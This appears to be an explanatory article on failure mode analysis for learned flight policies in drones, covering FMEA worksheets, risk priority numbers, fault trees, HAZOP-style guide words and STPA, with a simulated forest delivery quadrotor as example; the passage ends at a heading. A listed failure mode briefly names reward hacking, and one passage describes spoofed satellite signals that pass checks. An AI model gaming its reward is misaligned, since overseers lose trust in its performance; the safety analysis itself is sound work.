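# Failure mode analysis and mitigation for learned autonomy in unmanned aircraft

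## What can fail when a learned policy flies the aircraft

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person on the ground may steer it, or it may follow a stored route. In some aircraft, a learned policy does part of the steering. This policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings and estimates (the observation) to flight commands. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the function's internal numbers, sometimes millions of them, adjusting them until the commands score well in simulated flights or resemble an expert's. Engineers use failure mode analysis to list the ways a machine can stop doing what people require of it, work out the consequences of each, and decide what to change. They developed its methods for parts that wear out and programs that people write, rather than for learned policies.

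*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful example: a simulated quadrotor (a craft with four rotors) that delivers packages in a forest. It takes off from a pad, crosses open air, flies between the trees and sets its load down at a target. It carries lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, a GPS receiver, and an inertial unit that senses acceleration and rotation. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from any obstacle, and leave the package within 0.5 m of the target. The simulation models the aircraft as a Crazyflie 2.0, a research drone of about 30 grams, so the package is notional and the example is useful for its mission and limits.

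### One control cycle

Flight control is a loop that repeats many times a second. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) put a learned policy into this loop on a real Crazyflie quadrotor. An inertial unit, an optical-flow sensor and a range sensor produce raw readings. A Kalman filter combines these into a state estimate by weighing the noisy measurements against a prediction of the craft's motion. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 22 numbers: the distance from the desired position along three axes, nine numbers for attitude, three each for velocity and rotation rate, and the four numbers of its own previous command. It also receives the 31 preceding sets. It returns a total thrust and three desired rotation rates. A conventional PID controller turns these into motor signals, correcting for the size, accumulated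 sum and trend of the error. The motors change speed after a short lag, the craft moves, and the sensors measure the new state. The policy ran on a computer off the aircraft, so the loop also included a data link.

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar split, with the policy running at 50 Hz and the low-level controller beneath it at 200 Hz. At 15 m/s, an aircraft travels 0.3 m between commands from a 50 Hz policy. That is more than the forest quadrotor's entire 0.25 m margin, so at top speed such a policy has to start its turn several cycles before the aircraft begins to use up that margin.

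Learning can sit at several places in the loop, alone or in combination.

| Where learning sits | What the function takes in | What it returns | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | A spoken or written request, camera images | A goal for the flight | The wrong doorstep |
| Traffic separation | Positions and velocities of nearby aircraft | A turn, a climb or a change of speed | A turn towards the other aircraft |
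| Navigation | Images or ranges, state estimate, goal | A velocity or a short path | A path through a branch |
| Perception | Raw images or lidar returns | Objects, free space, a landing spot | A cable missing from the picture |
| Low-level control | State estimate, desired position | Rotation rates and thrust, or motor commands | Too little thrust for the load |

The consequences of a policy's mistake depend partly on whether a conventional controller still sits between the policy and the motors. Saj and colleagues kept the PID controller there. *Neural Networks*, a documentation page for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes an experimental module in which a network replaces the entire conventional controller, taking 15 numbers as input and producing four motor forces. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) trained policies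 for this module in a simulator and flew them on real hardware.

Designers must also choose how much of the control loop one network should cover. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, distinguish end-to-end designs, in which a single network turns sensor data into commands, from modular designs, in which a perception component passes a model of the world to a separate planner. They concentrate on modular designs, partly because a person can tell what each component is for. An end-to-end design has fewer separate parts for an analyst to examine.

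### How training shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward scores each step. The training algorithm then changes the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. What it tries to raise is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, r_t for the reward at step t, T for the last step and E for the average over many flights. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Saj and colleagues and Senczyszyn and colleagues all set it to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for about 60% of its full value, and one five seconds ahead for about 8%. The reward that Saj and colleagues used subtracts 30 times the squared distance from the desired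 position, with smaller deductions for speed, rotation and jerky commands. It adds 4 for every step in the air and subtracts 100 for a crash. The penalty for a crash five seconds away therefore counts about as much as the reward for two steps in the air. The formula gives no weight to anything it omits, including whether a person is standing underneath.

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations of the desired behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward to score behaviour (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, records an expert's observations and commands and fits the network to minimise the squared difference between its commands and the expert's. *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025) lists not needing a hand-made reward as one of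 the method's advantages, but reports that plain cloning often fails in practice. One reason is that the network averages the expert's commands. If the expert passed a tree sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the average command points at the trunk. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes this problem in general terms and also a worse one, in which small errors carry the aircraft off the expert's track into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the errors grow.

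Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, cloned an expert from about 5.5 million frames of simulated forest flight. The policy's first velocity command had a median error of only 0.02 m/s on expert frames held back from training, but the policy failed all 60 missions when it flew on its own. To find out which inputs the network was using, Lee swapped them one at a time between frames. Swapping the previous command changed the output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while swapping the image or goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. The network was repeating its last command, which is nearly correct on an expert's smooth path but doesn't steer the aircraft around trees. Lee then used DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the learner flies and the expert labels the states it gets into. This produced the first successes, though the best policy still completed only 21.1% of 180 missions.

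Some projects use both kinds of training. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), reinforcement learning first produces a policy that receives the aircraft's exact velocity, which is unavailable in real flight. A second network then learns to reproduce the first policy's behaviour without that input.

Neither method removes the problem of distribution shift, a difference between training and flight conditions. Saj and colleagues measured its effect by adding weight to the aircraft. Their simplest policy, trained without disturbances, held position with a root-mean-square error of 0.074 m at normal mass, 0.101 m with 15% extra mass and 0.160 m with 25% extra. Its thrust suited the lighter aircraft, so the heavier one flew too low. Delivery drones face this shift routinely because their mass changes every time they drop off a package. The usual remedy is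 to train under randomly varied disturbances, but the policy Saj and colleagues trained this way oscillated so badly at normal mass that they judged it unsafe to fly with heavier loads.

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) divides the gap between simulator and reality into mismatched dynamics and mismatched appearance, such as lighting and texture. It gives a motor time constant of about 0.15 s for physical nano-drones, while Saj and colleagues assumed 0.03 s, about a fifth of that, in their simulator for a similarly very small aircraft.

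### Faults, failure modes, hazards and losses

The terms for describing these failures predate learned policies. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A failure mode is one form that departure can take; for a single part or function, it is a specific way of no longer doing what is required. An error is the wrong internal state that leads to the failure, and a fault is the actual or supposed cause of the error. To describe the consequences, Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a loss as anything unacceptable to the system's stakeholders and a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions.

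Suppose sap smears part of the forest quadrotor's lidar window. The sap is the fault. The error is that the distance data in the computer now show open space where a trunk stands. The lidar's failure mode is "reports no obstacle where there is one". The hazard is that the quadrotor comes within 0.25 m of the trunk. If it hits the trunk and drops onto a walker, the injury and the broken aircraft are losses.

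An aircraft that passes 0.1 m from the trunk and flies on has been in a hazard without suffering a loss. Even with a clean lidar, an aircraft reaches the same hazard if its policy turns too late. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise against entries such as "brake failure" in a list of hazards, because a hazard should describe the whole system without specifying the cause. Senczyszyn and colleagues follow this advice for the forest quadrotor. The hazards they list are coming too close to an obstacle or another aircraft, not reaching the destination, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. Their losses are death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and a failed mission.

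### Inputs, goals and actions

A learned policy can issue a bad command because it received faulty inputs, because its designers or users asked it to do the wrong thing, or because it computed the wrong command from sound information. These three classes of failure need different remedies.

The most familiar failures are false or missing inputs, which can endanger the aircraft even when the policy is perfect. A GPS receiver may report a position 30 m off, a camera may face low sun, or a lidar may register rain as the ground. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) attributes the crashes of two Amazon MK30 delivery drones in December 2024 to this lidar error.

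A wrong goal can come from the reward, the training environment or an instruction. Ellis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to go to a green cell in a grid, while its programmer believes it has learned to go to the goal cell. No test can distinguish the two as long as the goal is green. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) classifies the failed missions of agents that follow instructions. In some of them, the agent reaches the right area, perhaps without any flying error, but misidentifies the object it was sent to find.

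The remaining failure is choosing the wrong action despite good inputs and the right goal. Lee's cloned policy is an example, because it had both the image and the goal but they barely affected the command.

Real accidents do not always fit one class. On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the boom of the same mobile crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), the morning obstacle scan took place at about 06:58, and the next was due around midday. A crew erected the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone struck it at 09:49, on a route planned at about 200 feet above the ground. The failure could be classed as a missing input, because the route relied on a scan that was almost three hours old. It could also be classed as a wrong action, because neither aircraft avoided the boom in daylight with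 ten miles of visibility. AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology and would change its procedures, which is the remedy for a missing input. An analysis limited to the aircraft would instead call for better onboard detection and avoidance. The account does not establish that a learned function played any part, but the same ambiguity would arise if one had.

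Wind poses a smaller version of the same problem. Saj and colleagues point out that tiny drones have no sensor for outside forces, so a policy that lets a gust push the drone into a branch arguably lacked an input. But they trained a second network to estimate these forces from recent motion and motor signals, and a policy using its estimates held position to 0.030 m under the 25% load. Much of the information was therefore available, although the plain policy had never received the motor signals. Recording such a case under both classes is sensible because a single label would hide one of the two remedies.

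Sometimes the evidence needed to classify a failure is still missing. Gil (2026), in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, reports that an Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage while taking off in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration was still investigating at the time of the report. The crash would leave much the same wreckage whether the sensors missed the cable or registered it and the aircraft flew into it anyway.

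### Why older methods strain

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a traditional method, uses a table to list each way a part can fail, along with the effects, causes and controls. Fault tree analysis, also traditional, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Senczyszyn and colleagues argue that both methods depend on dividing a system into modules with definite functions, and that a network that maps observations to commands has no such modules.

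An accident can also happen without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines about 40 m above the surface because the unfolding legs had produced a false touchdown signal. Engineers expected such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the sensors and the code both behaved as designed. Accidents of this kind are one reason for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to find unsafe commands in the control loop whether or not a component has failed. The lander ran ordinary code, so this problem is not specific to learned policies.

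They do add two others. An engineer can read ordinary code line by line and find the condition that stops the engines, but the networks in Lee's system hold 18 million trained numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction like "turn before the tree". Lee found the copying fault by swapping inputs and watching the output. Such tests can expose a behavior that someone thinks to test for, but they don't identify the rest.

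The other difficulty is the lack of a specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that training data take the place of a detailed account of the required behaviour, and that writing down the correct output for every input is out of reach in all but trivial cases. What engineers can write is a conditional promise:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

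The learned system's output M(i) must meet the guarantee G for every input i that meets the assumptions A. For the forest quadrotor, A might set a maximum wind speed and G might require commands that preserve the 0.25 m separation. Burton concedes that nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system, so the evidence for it has to come from samples. The network still returns a command outside the range of its training data, where the data do not determine the right command and the designers have not specified it. Burton developed the argument for networks that learn from labelled examples and expects it to apply to reinforcement learning too.

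The older vocabulary still works fairly well here. The definition by Avižienis and colleagues already counts it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification, and motors, batteries and receivers still fail in ways that a parts list captures. The larger difference is in repair. The lander's engineers could have prevented the loss by writing down one missing requirement. The nearest equivalent for a learned policy is more training, which may alter behaviour that was previously sound. Lee's policy completed 21.1% of its missions after the first round of DAgger, but only 12.8% after the second.

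## Writing the list of failure modes and ranking them

A failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a system and works up to the harm they can do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) outlines seven steps: list the functions, identify how each could fail, trace the effects, name the causes, name the existing controls, calculate a priority score and assign actions. According to NASA's software handbook, the technique needs a fairly detailed design, so a team working from an early architecture can complete only a preliminary version.

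For a learned policy, the worksheet also has to identify the trained version it covers. Each time the policy is retrained, analysts have to reassess every row that depends on its commands.

### Boundary, team and records

The team starts by deciding what counts as part of the system. For the forest quadrotor, a useful boundary includes the aircraft, the ground station, the data link, the person who attaches the package and the software that supplies the delivery target. Trees, walkers and weather are treated as external conditions. If the boundary includes only the airframe, the worksheet will omit failures such as a wrong delivery address.

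The next step is to draw a block diagram of the functions and the interfaces between them. A draft procedure from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center counts as an interface any point where parts, programs, people or procedures have to be compatible. The policy has one interface where observations come in and another where commands go out. Suppose the simulator supplied distances in metres but the aircraft's lidar driver supplies centimetres. Each part works as its designers intended, but a trunk 2 m away looks 200 m away and the aircraft flies into it.

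Together, the people writing the list need to know the whole aircraft. In *Failure Mode Effects Analysis and Flight Testing for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Glaab and Logan assembled specialists in navigation, sensors, automation, operations, structures, propulsion, aerodynamics, communications, and stability and control to analyze small delivery-sized drones. Analyzing a learned policy requires at least two more people, one who trained it and one who built the simulator and knows what it leaves out. Someone who flies or maintains the aircraft should also take part.

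The team should bring the block diagram, the reward formula, the ranges of wind, mass and sensor noise used in training, test results for this version of the policy, flight logs, maintenance records and incident reports. Memory is a poor substitute for incident reports. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the worksheets of two hospital teams, who had analysed the use of two antibiotics, with the hospitals' incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most common failure in the database. The sample is small and comes from medicine, but an aviation team could make a similar omission by listing turns that the policy makes badly and forgetting turns that it fails to make.

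### Filling in the rows

The worksheet below covers six failure modes. It assumes an aircraft of several kilograms with the forest quadrotor's mission and limits, since a 30-gram research drone could hardly injure anyone.

| Function | Failure mode | Local effect, then system effect | Possible cause | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure range | False lidar return: an obstacle appears in open air | Policy swerves; aircraft clips a branch | Raindrop on the lidar window | Filter that drops single stray points |
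| Measure range | Missing lidar return: a trunk appears as open space | Policy holds its course; aircraft hits the trunk and falls | Sap on the window | Window check before take-off |
| Estimate position | Estimate freezes at its last value | Policy keeps correcting an error that never shrinks; aircraft overshoots into the trees | Stalled filter program | Check on the age of each estimate |
| Supply delivery target | Target is the wrong clearing | Policy flies well to the wrong place; package is lost | Out-of-date map | Sender confirms a point on a map |
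| Avoid obstacles | Policy starts its turn too late | Path crosses the 0.25 m margin; aircraft hits a trunk and falls | Real motors respond more slowly than simulated ones | Simulated test flights |
| Produce thrust | One motor stops | Thrust becomes lopsided; aircraft falls out of control | Broken wire | Motor test before take-off |

The lidar gets two rows because it can report false obstacles or miss real ones. A filter that removes stray points may help with raindrops, but it can't recover a missing tree trunk, and an aggressive filter could delete a thin branch.

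Separating a failure's local effects from its system effects shows where the failure can still be interrupted. When the position estimate freezes, the policy responds sensibly to a plausible but outdated position, which is the local effect. Checking the estimate's age at that point can catch the problem before the aircraft leaves its path, which is the system effect.

The policy itself has no separate parts, so the team can list what its commands are supposed to achieve and ask how each could go wrong. Senczyszyn and colleagues did something similar within STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands, listing avoidance that is absent, unneeded, too late or too weak. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) offers further prompts. Its list of unintended failures includes reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended job), harmful side effects, distribution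 shift, common corruptions such as noisy or tilted images, and incomplete testing. Several of these, such as distribution shift, belong in the cause column because they don't describe what the aircraft does, as "starts its turn too late" would.

### Scores and the risk priority number

Most teams then score each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how often the failure arises, and detectability (D) how hard it is to notice before it does harm. The risk priority number is their product:

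$$\mathrm{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

Detectability scales can run in either direction, so it is worth checking which one a source uses. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives the usual convention, in which 10 means hardest to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale on which 10 means most likely to be detected, but they still treat a higher product of the scores as a higher risk. A team that followed their description would move its most easily detected failures up the list.

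The scores here are invented for illustration. A severity of 10 means the failure may kill someone, 9 means it may seriously injure someone, 7 means it damages the aircraft, and 5 means the delivery fails.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy turns too late | 9 | 2–6 | 8 | 144–432 | Measure turn timing with slower simulated motors |
| Missing lidar return | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | Treat a direction with no echo as unknown |
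| False lidar return | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 | Replay lidar recordings from rain to the policy |
| One motor stops | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | Add spare motors, or route away from footpaths |
| Wrong delivery target | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | Compare the target with the order before take-off |
| Frozen position estimate | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 | Start a controlled descent when the estimate is stale |

Each action also needs an owner, a date and a new score once the work is done.

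Team members should score each failure mode alone before discussing it as a group. At a British radiotherapy centre, individual scores differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failure modes, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. An early group discussion would have hidden most of that disagreement.

Detectability scores need particular scrutiny. The frozen estimate scores 4 because a stale value is easy to catch, but other position errors are not. Navigation software commonly compares each satellite measurement with the estimator's prediction and checks whether the gap is too large. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) studies false satellite signals that stay within this test's limits and derives conditions under which they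 still degrade a learned policy's navigation. A slow, false drift in position therefore needs its own row, with a detectability score near 10.

### Why equal numbers can hide unequal risks

In the table, a stopped motor, which may kill a walker, scores 100 (10 × 2 × 5). A wrong delivery target, which means someone loses a package, has the same score (5 × 5 × 4). The frozen estimate, which may cause a serious injury, ranks below both.

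Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between values. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) concludes that statements such as "twice the risk" and averages across raters therefore lack formal validity.

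Shebl and colleagues describe further objections that Bowles had raised. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. Small changes in scores also have uneven effects. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has a product of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

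*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) challenges the idea that detectability makes a hazard less severe. For an aircraft, detection helps only if the warning leaves time to act. Telemetry may report a stopped motor within milliseconds, but a quadrotor has no spare motor to replace the lost thrust, so the report alone should not lower the failure's priority.

The car industry, a heavy user of the method, has moved away from ranking failures by the product of their scores. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008) suggested that teams not use it as their main way to assess risk. In 2019, the group and its German counterpart introduced action priority, a look-up table that gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. The table sorts failures into high (the team must act), medium (it should act) and low (it could act, and keeps monitoring the failure).

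Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) compared action priority with a traditional rule in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, using 63 failure modes scored by nine physicists. The traditional rule selected the quarter of modes with the highest risk priority numbers, plus any mode with a severity of 8 or more. When they combined each mode's highest severity score with its lowest occurrence score and average detectability score, action priority selected seven modes. The traditional rule selected the same seven and 23 others.

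They preferred the shorter list and judged action priority less sensitive to disagreement between raters. Their counts make that judgment doubtful, because across three ways of combining the scores, action priority selected between 7 and 38 modes, while the traditional rule selected between 24 and 30. The list of seven also left out a collision with a patient, which had a severity of 9, probably because its occurrence score was so low.

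So a severity-weighted table can still drop a severe failure that people believe is rare. For an aircraft that can fall on someone, a safer rule is to sort the rows by severity, then by occurrence, and to require either an action or a written reason for every row with a severity score of 9 or 10. This puts the stopped motor at the top of the quadrotor's list and moves the wrong delivery target to the bottom.

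### Why occurrence is hard to score

An engineer can look up how often similar motors have failed. The lowest likelihood rating that Glaab and Logan used requires this kind of history, with no known occurrences on similar products "with many running hours". A newly trained policy has no such history, and its predecessor's hours may not count because training has changed the function that chooses the commands.

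A policy's failure rate also depends heavily on where it flies. If *c* stands for a set of conditions, such as low sun or wet leaves, then the chance of failure on an encounter with a tree is

$$P(\text{fail})=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{fail}\mid c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy turns too late in 5% of encounters with thin bare branches and in 0.01% of all others. On a summer route where bare branches make up 1% of encounters, it fails about 6 times in 10,000. On a winter route where they make up 10%, the same policy fails about 51 times in 10,000, so an occurrence score based on the summer route would be far too low.

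That is why the row for late avoidance has a range of 2 to 6. Its risk priority number could be anywhere from 144 to 432, which is too wide a range to be much use for ranking. Until the team has measured failure rates in representative conditions, it can treat the score as high or record it as unknown.

Glaab and Logan found a practical way to rank failure modes. Their panel divided the aircraft into 15 subsystems, including the battery, motors, autopilot, GPS, wiring and telemetry. It rated likelihood from A (extremely unlikely) to E (frequent) and effects from I (none) to V (catastrophic). It then sorted failures by the size of their effects and by its uncertainty about them. Failures with small, well-understood effects needed no further study. The panel treated failures with significant effects as engineering problems if uncertainty was low and assigned them to flight tests if it was high.

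Motor failure on multi-rotor aircraft fell into the last group, so the researchers caused it on purpose. They flew two six-motor drones, weighing 4.6 and 10.5 pounds, with a conventional autopilot and overrode the signal to one motor. When that motor stuck at its normal hovering speed, both aircraft held a stable hover with little difficulty. When it shut down completely, both could regain a hover but couldn't navigate properly, and the larger drone failed to turn a corner of its route. When it stuck at 50% or more above the hovering setting, neither could recover.

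A worksheet with a single row for "motor failure" would have missed the worst case, a motor that runs too fast. The panel was right to admit that it didn't know, and a team analyzing a learned policy will have many more occasions to do the same. But the list of 15 subsystems has only one entry for the autopilot, and most of a learned policy's failures would have to go there.

### Failure modes from mishap reports

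Rows can also come from past mishaps. In *What Went Wrong*, Andrade and Walsh used reports from SAFECOM, a US database in which aircrews and witnesses describe aviation safety problems. Of 21,503 reports filed between 1994 and 2021, 180 concerned drones in wildfire response.

They started with BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained it further on the SAFECOM reports and 2,102 of NASA's "lessons learned" documents to teach it engineering vocabulary. They then hand-labeled the failure modes, causes, effects, existing controls and recommendations in 160 of the NASA documents and trained the model to label such passages itself. They tested it on the 180 drone reports, which they had also labeled by hand.

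The model scored an average F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. For failure modes, recall was 0.52 but precision was only 0.19, so about four in five words labelled as failure modes were something else. In particular, the model confused causes with failure modes. The task is hard for people too. When both researchers marked the same documents, their agreement had an F1 of only about 0.59.

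Andrade and Walsh made the final list of failures by grouping the reports by hand into 24 clusters. The model filled in the columns with extracted phrases, some of them barely readable. The clusters include depleted batteries, loose casings, lost GPS, lost contact with the ground station, broken propeller arms and drones intruding into the airspace of firefighting aircraft.

They multiplied a likelihood score by an average severity score to rank the clusters. In NASA's *FMEA Results*, a fuller version of the table, failures of motors, motor mounts and propeller arms share the highest risk score, 3. Flight-plan errors and pilot errors each score 1.5, and loss of GPS scores 1.2. Airspace intrusions were the most frequent event but score only 0.27, because they rarely caused damage.

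That low score shows a weakness in ranking from records. The formula adds one point each for injury, damage and hazardous materials, and none of the reports involved an injury. Because it counts only harm that occurred, it leaves out the potential harm that a safety analysis has to include. A small drone that narrowly misses a helicopter scores zero. The likelihood score is also incomplete because it counts events per year without accounting for the number of flights. Andrade and Walsh add that only an expert can supply the detectability score.

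The reports include problems that don't fit Glaab and Logan's list of subsystems, such as a hobbyist in the wrong airspace or a mistake in the flight plan. The panel, however, could examine failures that no one had reported yet. Neither source is much help with learned policies, since none of the 24 named clusters identifies a learned function as what failed.

Newer language models can draft much of a worksheet. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the models speed up the writing and suggest new failure modes, but that they score severity, occurrence and detectability inconsistently and people still need to check the results.

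### Guide words for learned functions

Teams that run out of ideas can use guide words, a technique from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. Specialists combine the attributes of each system element with words such as "no", "more", "less", "early", "late" and "part of". For each combination, they look for a hazard, a cause and a remedy. For example, "late" plus "avoidance command" produces the fifth row of the quadrotor's worksheet, and "no" plus "position update" produces the frozen estimate.

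*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to machine learning under the name HILLS. HILLS applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process that produced the learned component, and the component's internal layers. "Less" can now mean too little data instead of too little water, and new words include "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

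Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. At the system level, the failure mode "no action" leads to an erratic path because the current carries the vehicle away. One cause is a loss of camera data, and one remedy is a separate acoustic guidance system. At the development level, the failure mode "wrong label" means that people have marked training images incorrectly, which leads to poor predictions. Within the network, an unsuitable setting in one layer may discard useful parts of the image.

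The development level is the most useful addition for the forest quadrotor because an ordinary parts list doesn't include training data. Combining "part of" with "simulated forest" soon leads an engineer to consider that every training tree may have been in full leaf. The innermost level is likely to be less useful, because knowing that a layer might extract the wrong features doesn't tell an engineer which trees the aircraft will hit. Qi and colleagues suggest stopping before that level if the team has already dealt with every hazard it found.

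The HILLS paper analysed only the vehicle's perception, although the full project also used reinforcement learning to plan motion. HILLS links the levels by matching guide words, which the paper acknowledges works only in the ideal case where experts choose identical words. The probabilities in the paper's sample causal model are illustrative. HILLS is therefore a good source of questions for identifying failure modes, but it provides no tested way to rank them.

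### From severity to a target rate

Functional hazard assessment can begin much earlier than FMEA, when a team knows what the aircraft must do but hasn't chosen the parts. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, describe its place in ARP 4761A, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. Experts list each function, the phase of flight, the ways the function could be lost or go wrong, the effects and the remedies, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. The results set the safety requirements, and engineers later check the design against them using FMEA and fault trees.

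For the forest quadrotor, one entry might be "obstacle avoidance lost without warning, while flying between trees". This entry applies equally to a learned policy and a conventional planner. The severity of the failure determines how rare it has to be.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit et al., 2026) demonstrates this step for a group of drones searching a thinly populated area for missing people.

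| Hazard | Severity | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide, with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| An unauthorised person controls the swarm | Catastrophic | Below 10⁻⁹ |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| Command link fails | Major | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Swarm fails to detect the search target | Minor | Below 10⁻³ |

A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours. The researchers chose it even though few people live below, because an out-of-control drone might leave its permitted area and enter other aircraft's airspace.

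These targets require an uncontrolled crash to be 10,000 times rarer than a failed search. In the quadrotor's worksheet, by contrast, a severity of 10 contributes only twice as much to the risk priority number as a severity of 5.

A target also lets engineers work out what the parts must achieve. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that a separate monitor catches a fraction *C* of those failures. The monitor itself fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To meet the crash target, they need

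$$10^{-4}(1-C)+10^{-8}<10^{-7}$$

so *C* must exceed 0.9991, and the monitor can miss at most about nine failures in 10,000. The whole exercise is on paper, with assumed failure rates and no flight tests. It also concerns a computer that breaks. There is no comparable standard rate to put in for a learned policy that runs perfectly and chooses the wrong turn.

Mbaye and colleagues also point out that the guideline gives little help in finding the functions, so the list varies with the expert who writes it. They add that conventional assessments tend to overlook hazards that arise from weather or interactions when nothing has failed. Severity, they note, also depends on location. The same crash is more serious in a town than on empty land, so an assessment for one delivery route may not hold for the next.

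### Combinations of failures

FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, and Rismani and colleagues observe that its users have to imagine the interactions between components. Fault trees handle combinations of failures by using gates to link the accident at the top to the events below it. An OR gate requires at least one of the events below it to happen, and an AND gate requires all of them.

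In Giacomossi and colleagues' tree for a mid-air collision within the swarm, two drones must be on a collision course and avoidance must fail. For avoidance to fail, both the shared planning that keeps the drones apart and each drone's own reactive avoidance must fail. The tree looks reassuring because of its AND gates, but the arithmetic behind such a gate is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

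If the failures are independent, the last term is the probability of B. Giacomossi and colleagues apply this to the two navigation channels on each drone. Each channel fails at about 10⁻⁴ per hour, so they put the chance of losing both at about 10⁻⁸, below the crash target. But if one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a shared power fault, the chance of losing both rises to about 10⁻⁶, ten times the target.

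Learned policies make it especially hard to justify assuming that failures are independent. A second computer running a copy of the forest quadrotor's policy would help if the first computer broke, but given the same lidar data, both copies would turn too late at the same tree. Two separately trained policies might also share this error if they learned in the same simulator and its motors responded too quickly. A fault tree can represent that shared cause only if someone on the team thinks to include it.

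## Tracing unsafe commands through the control loop

FMEA worksheets and fault trees both rely on someone thinking of the right failure. STPA makes the search more orderly by having analysts take each command that keeps the aircraft under control and work out when it would do harm. The same procedure applies to a learned policy, a conventional autopilot and a human operator, since all of them issue commands based on the information they receive.

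Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Teams usually move back and forth between the steps because later ones expose gaps in earlier ones.

### The four steps

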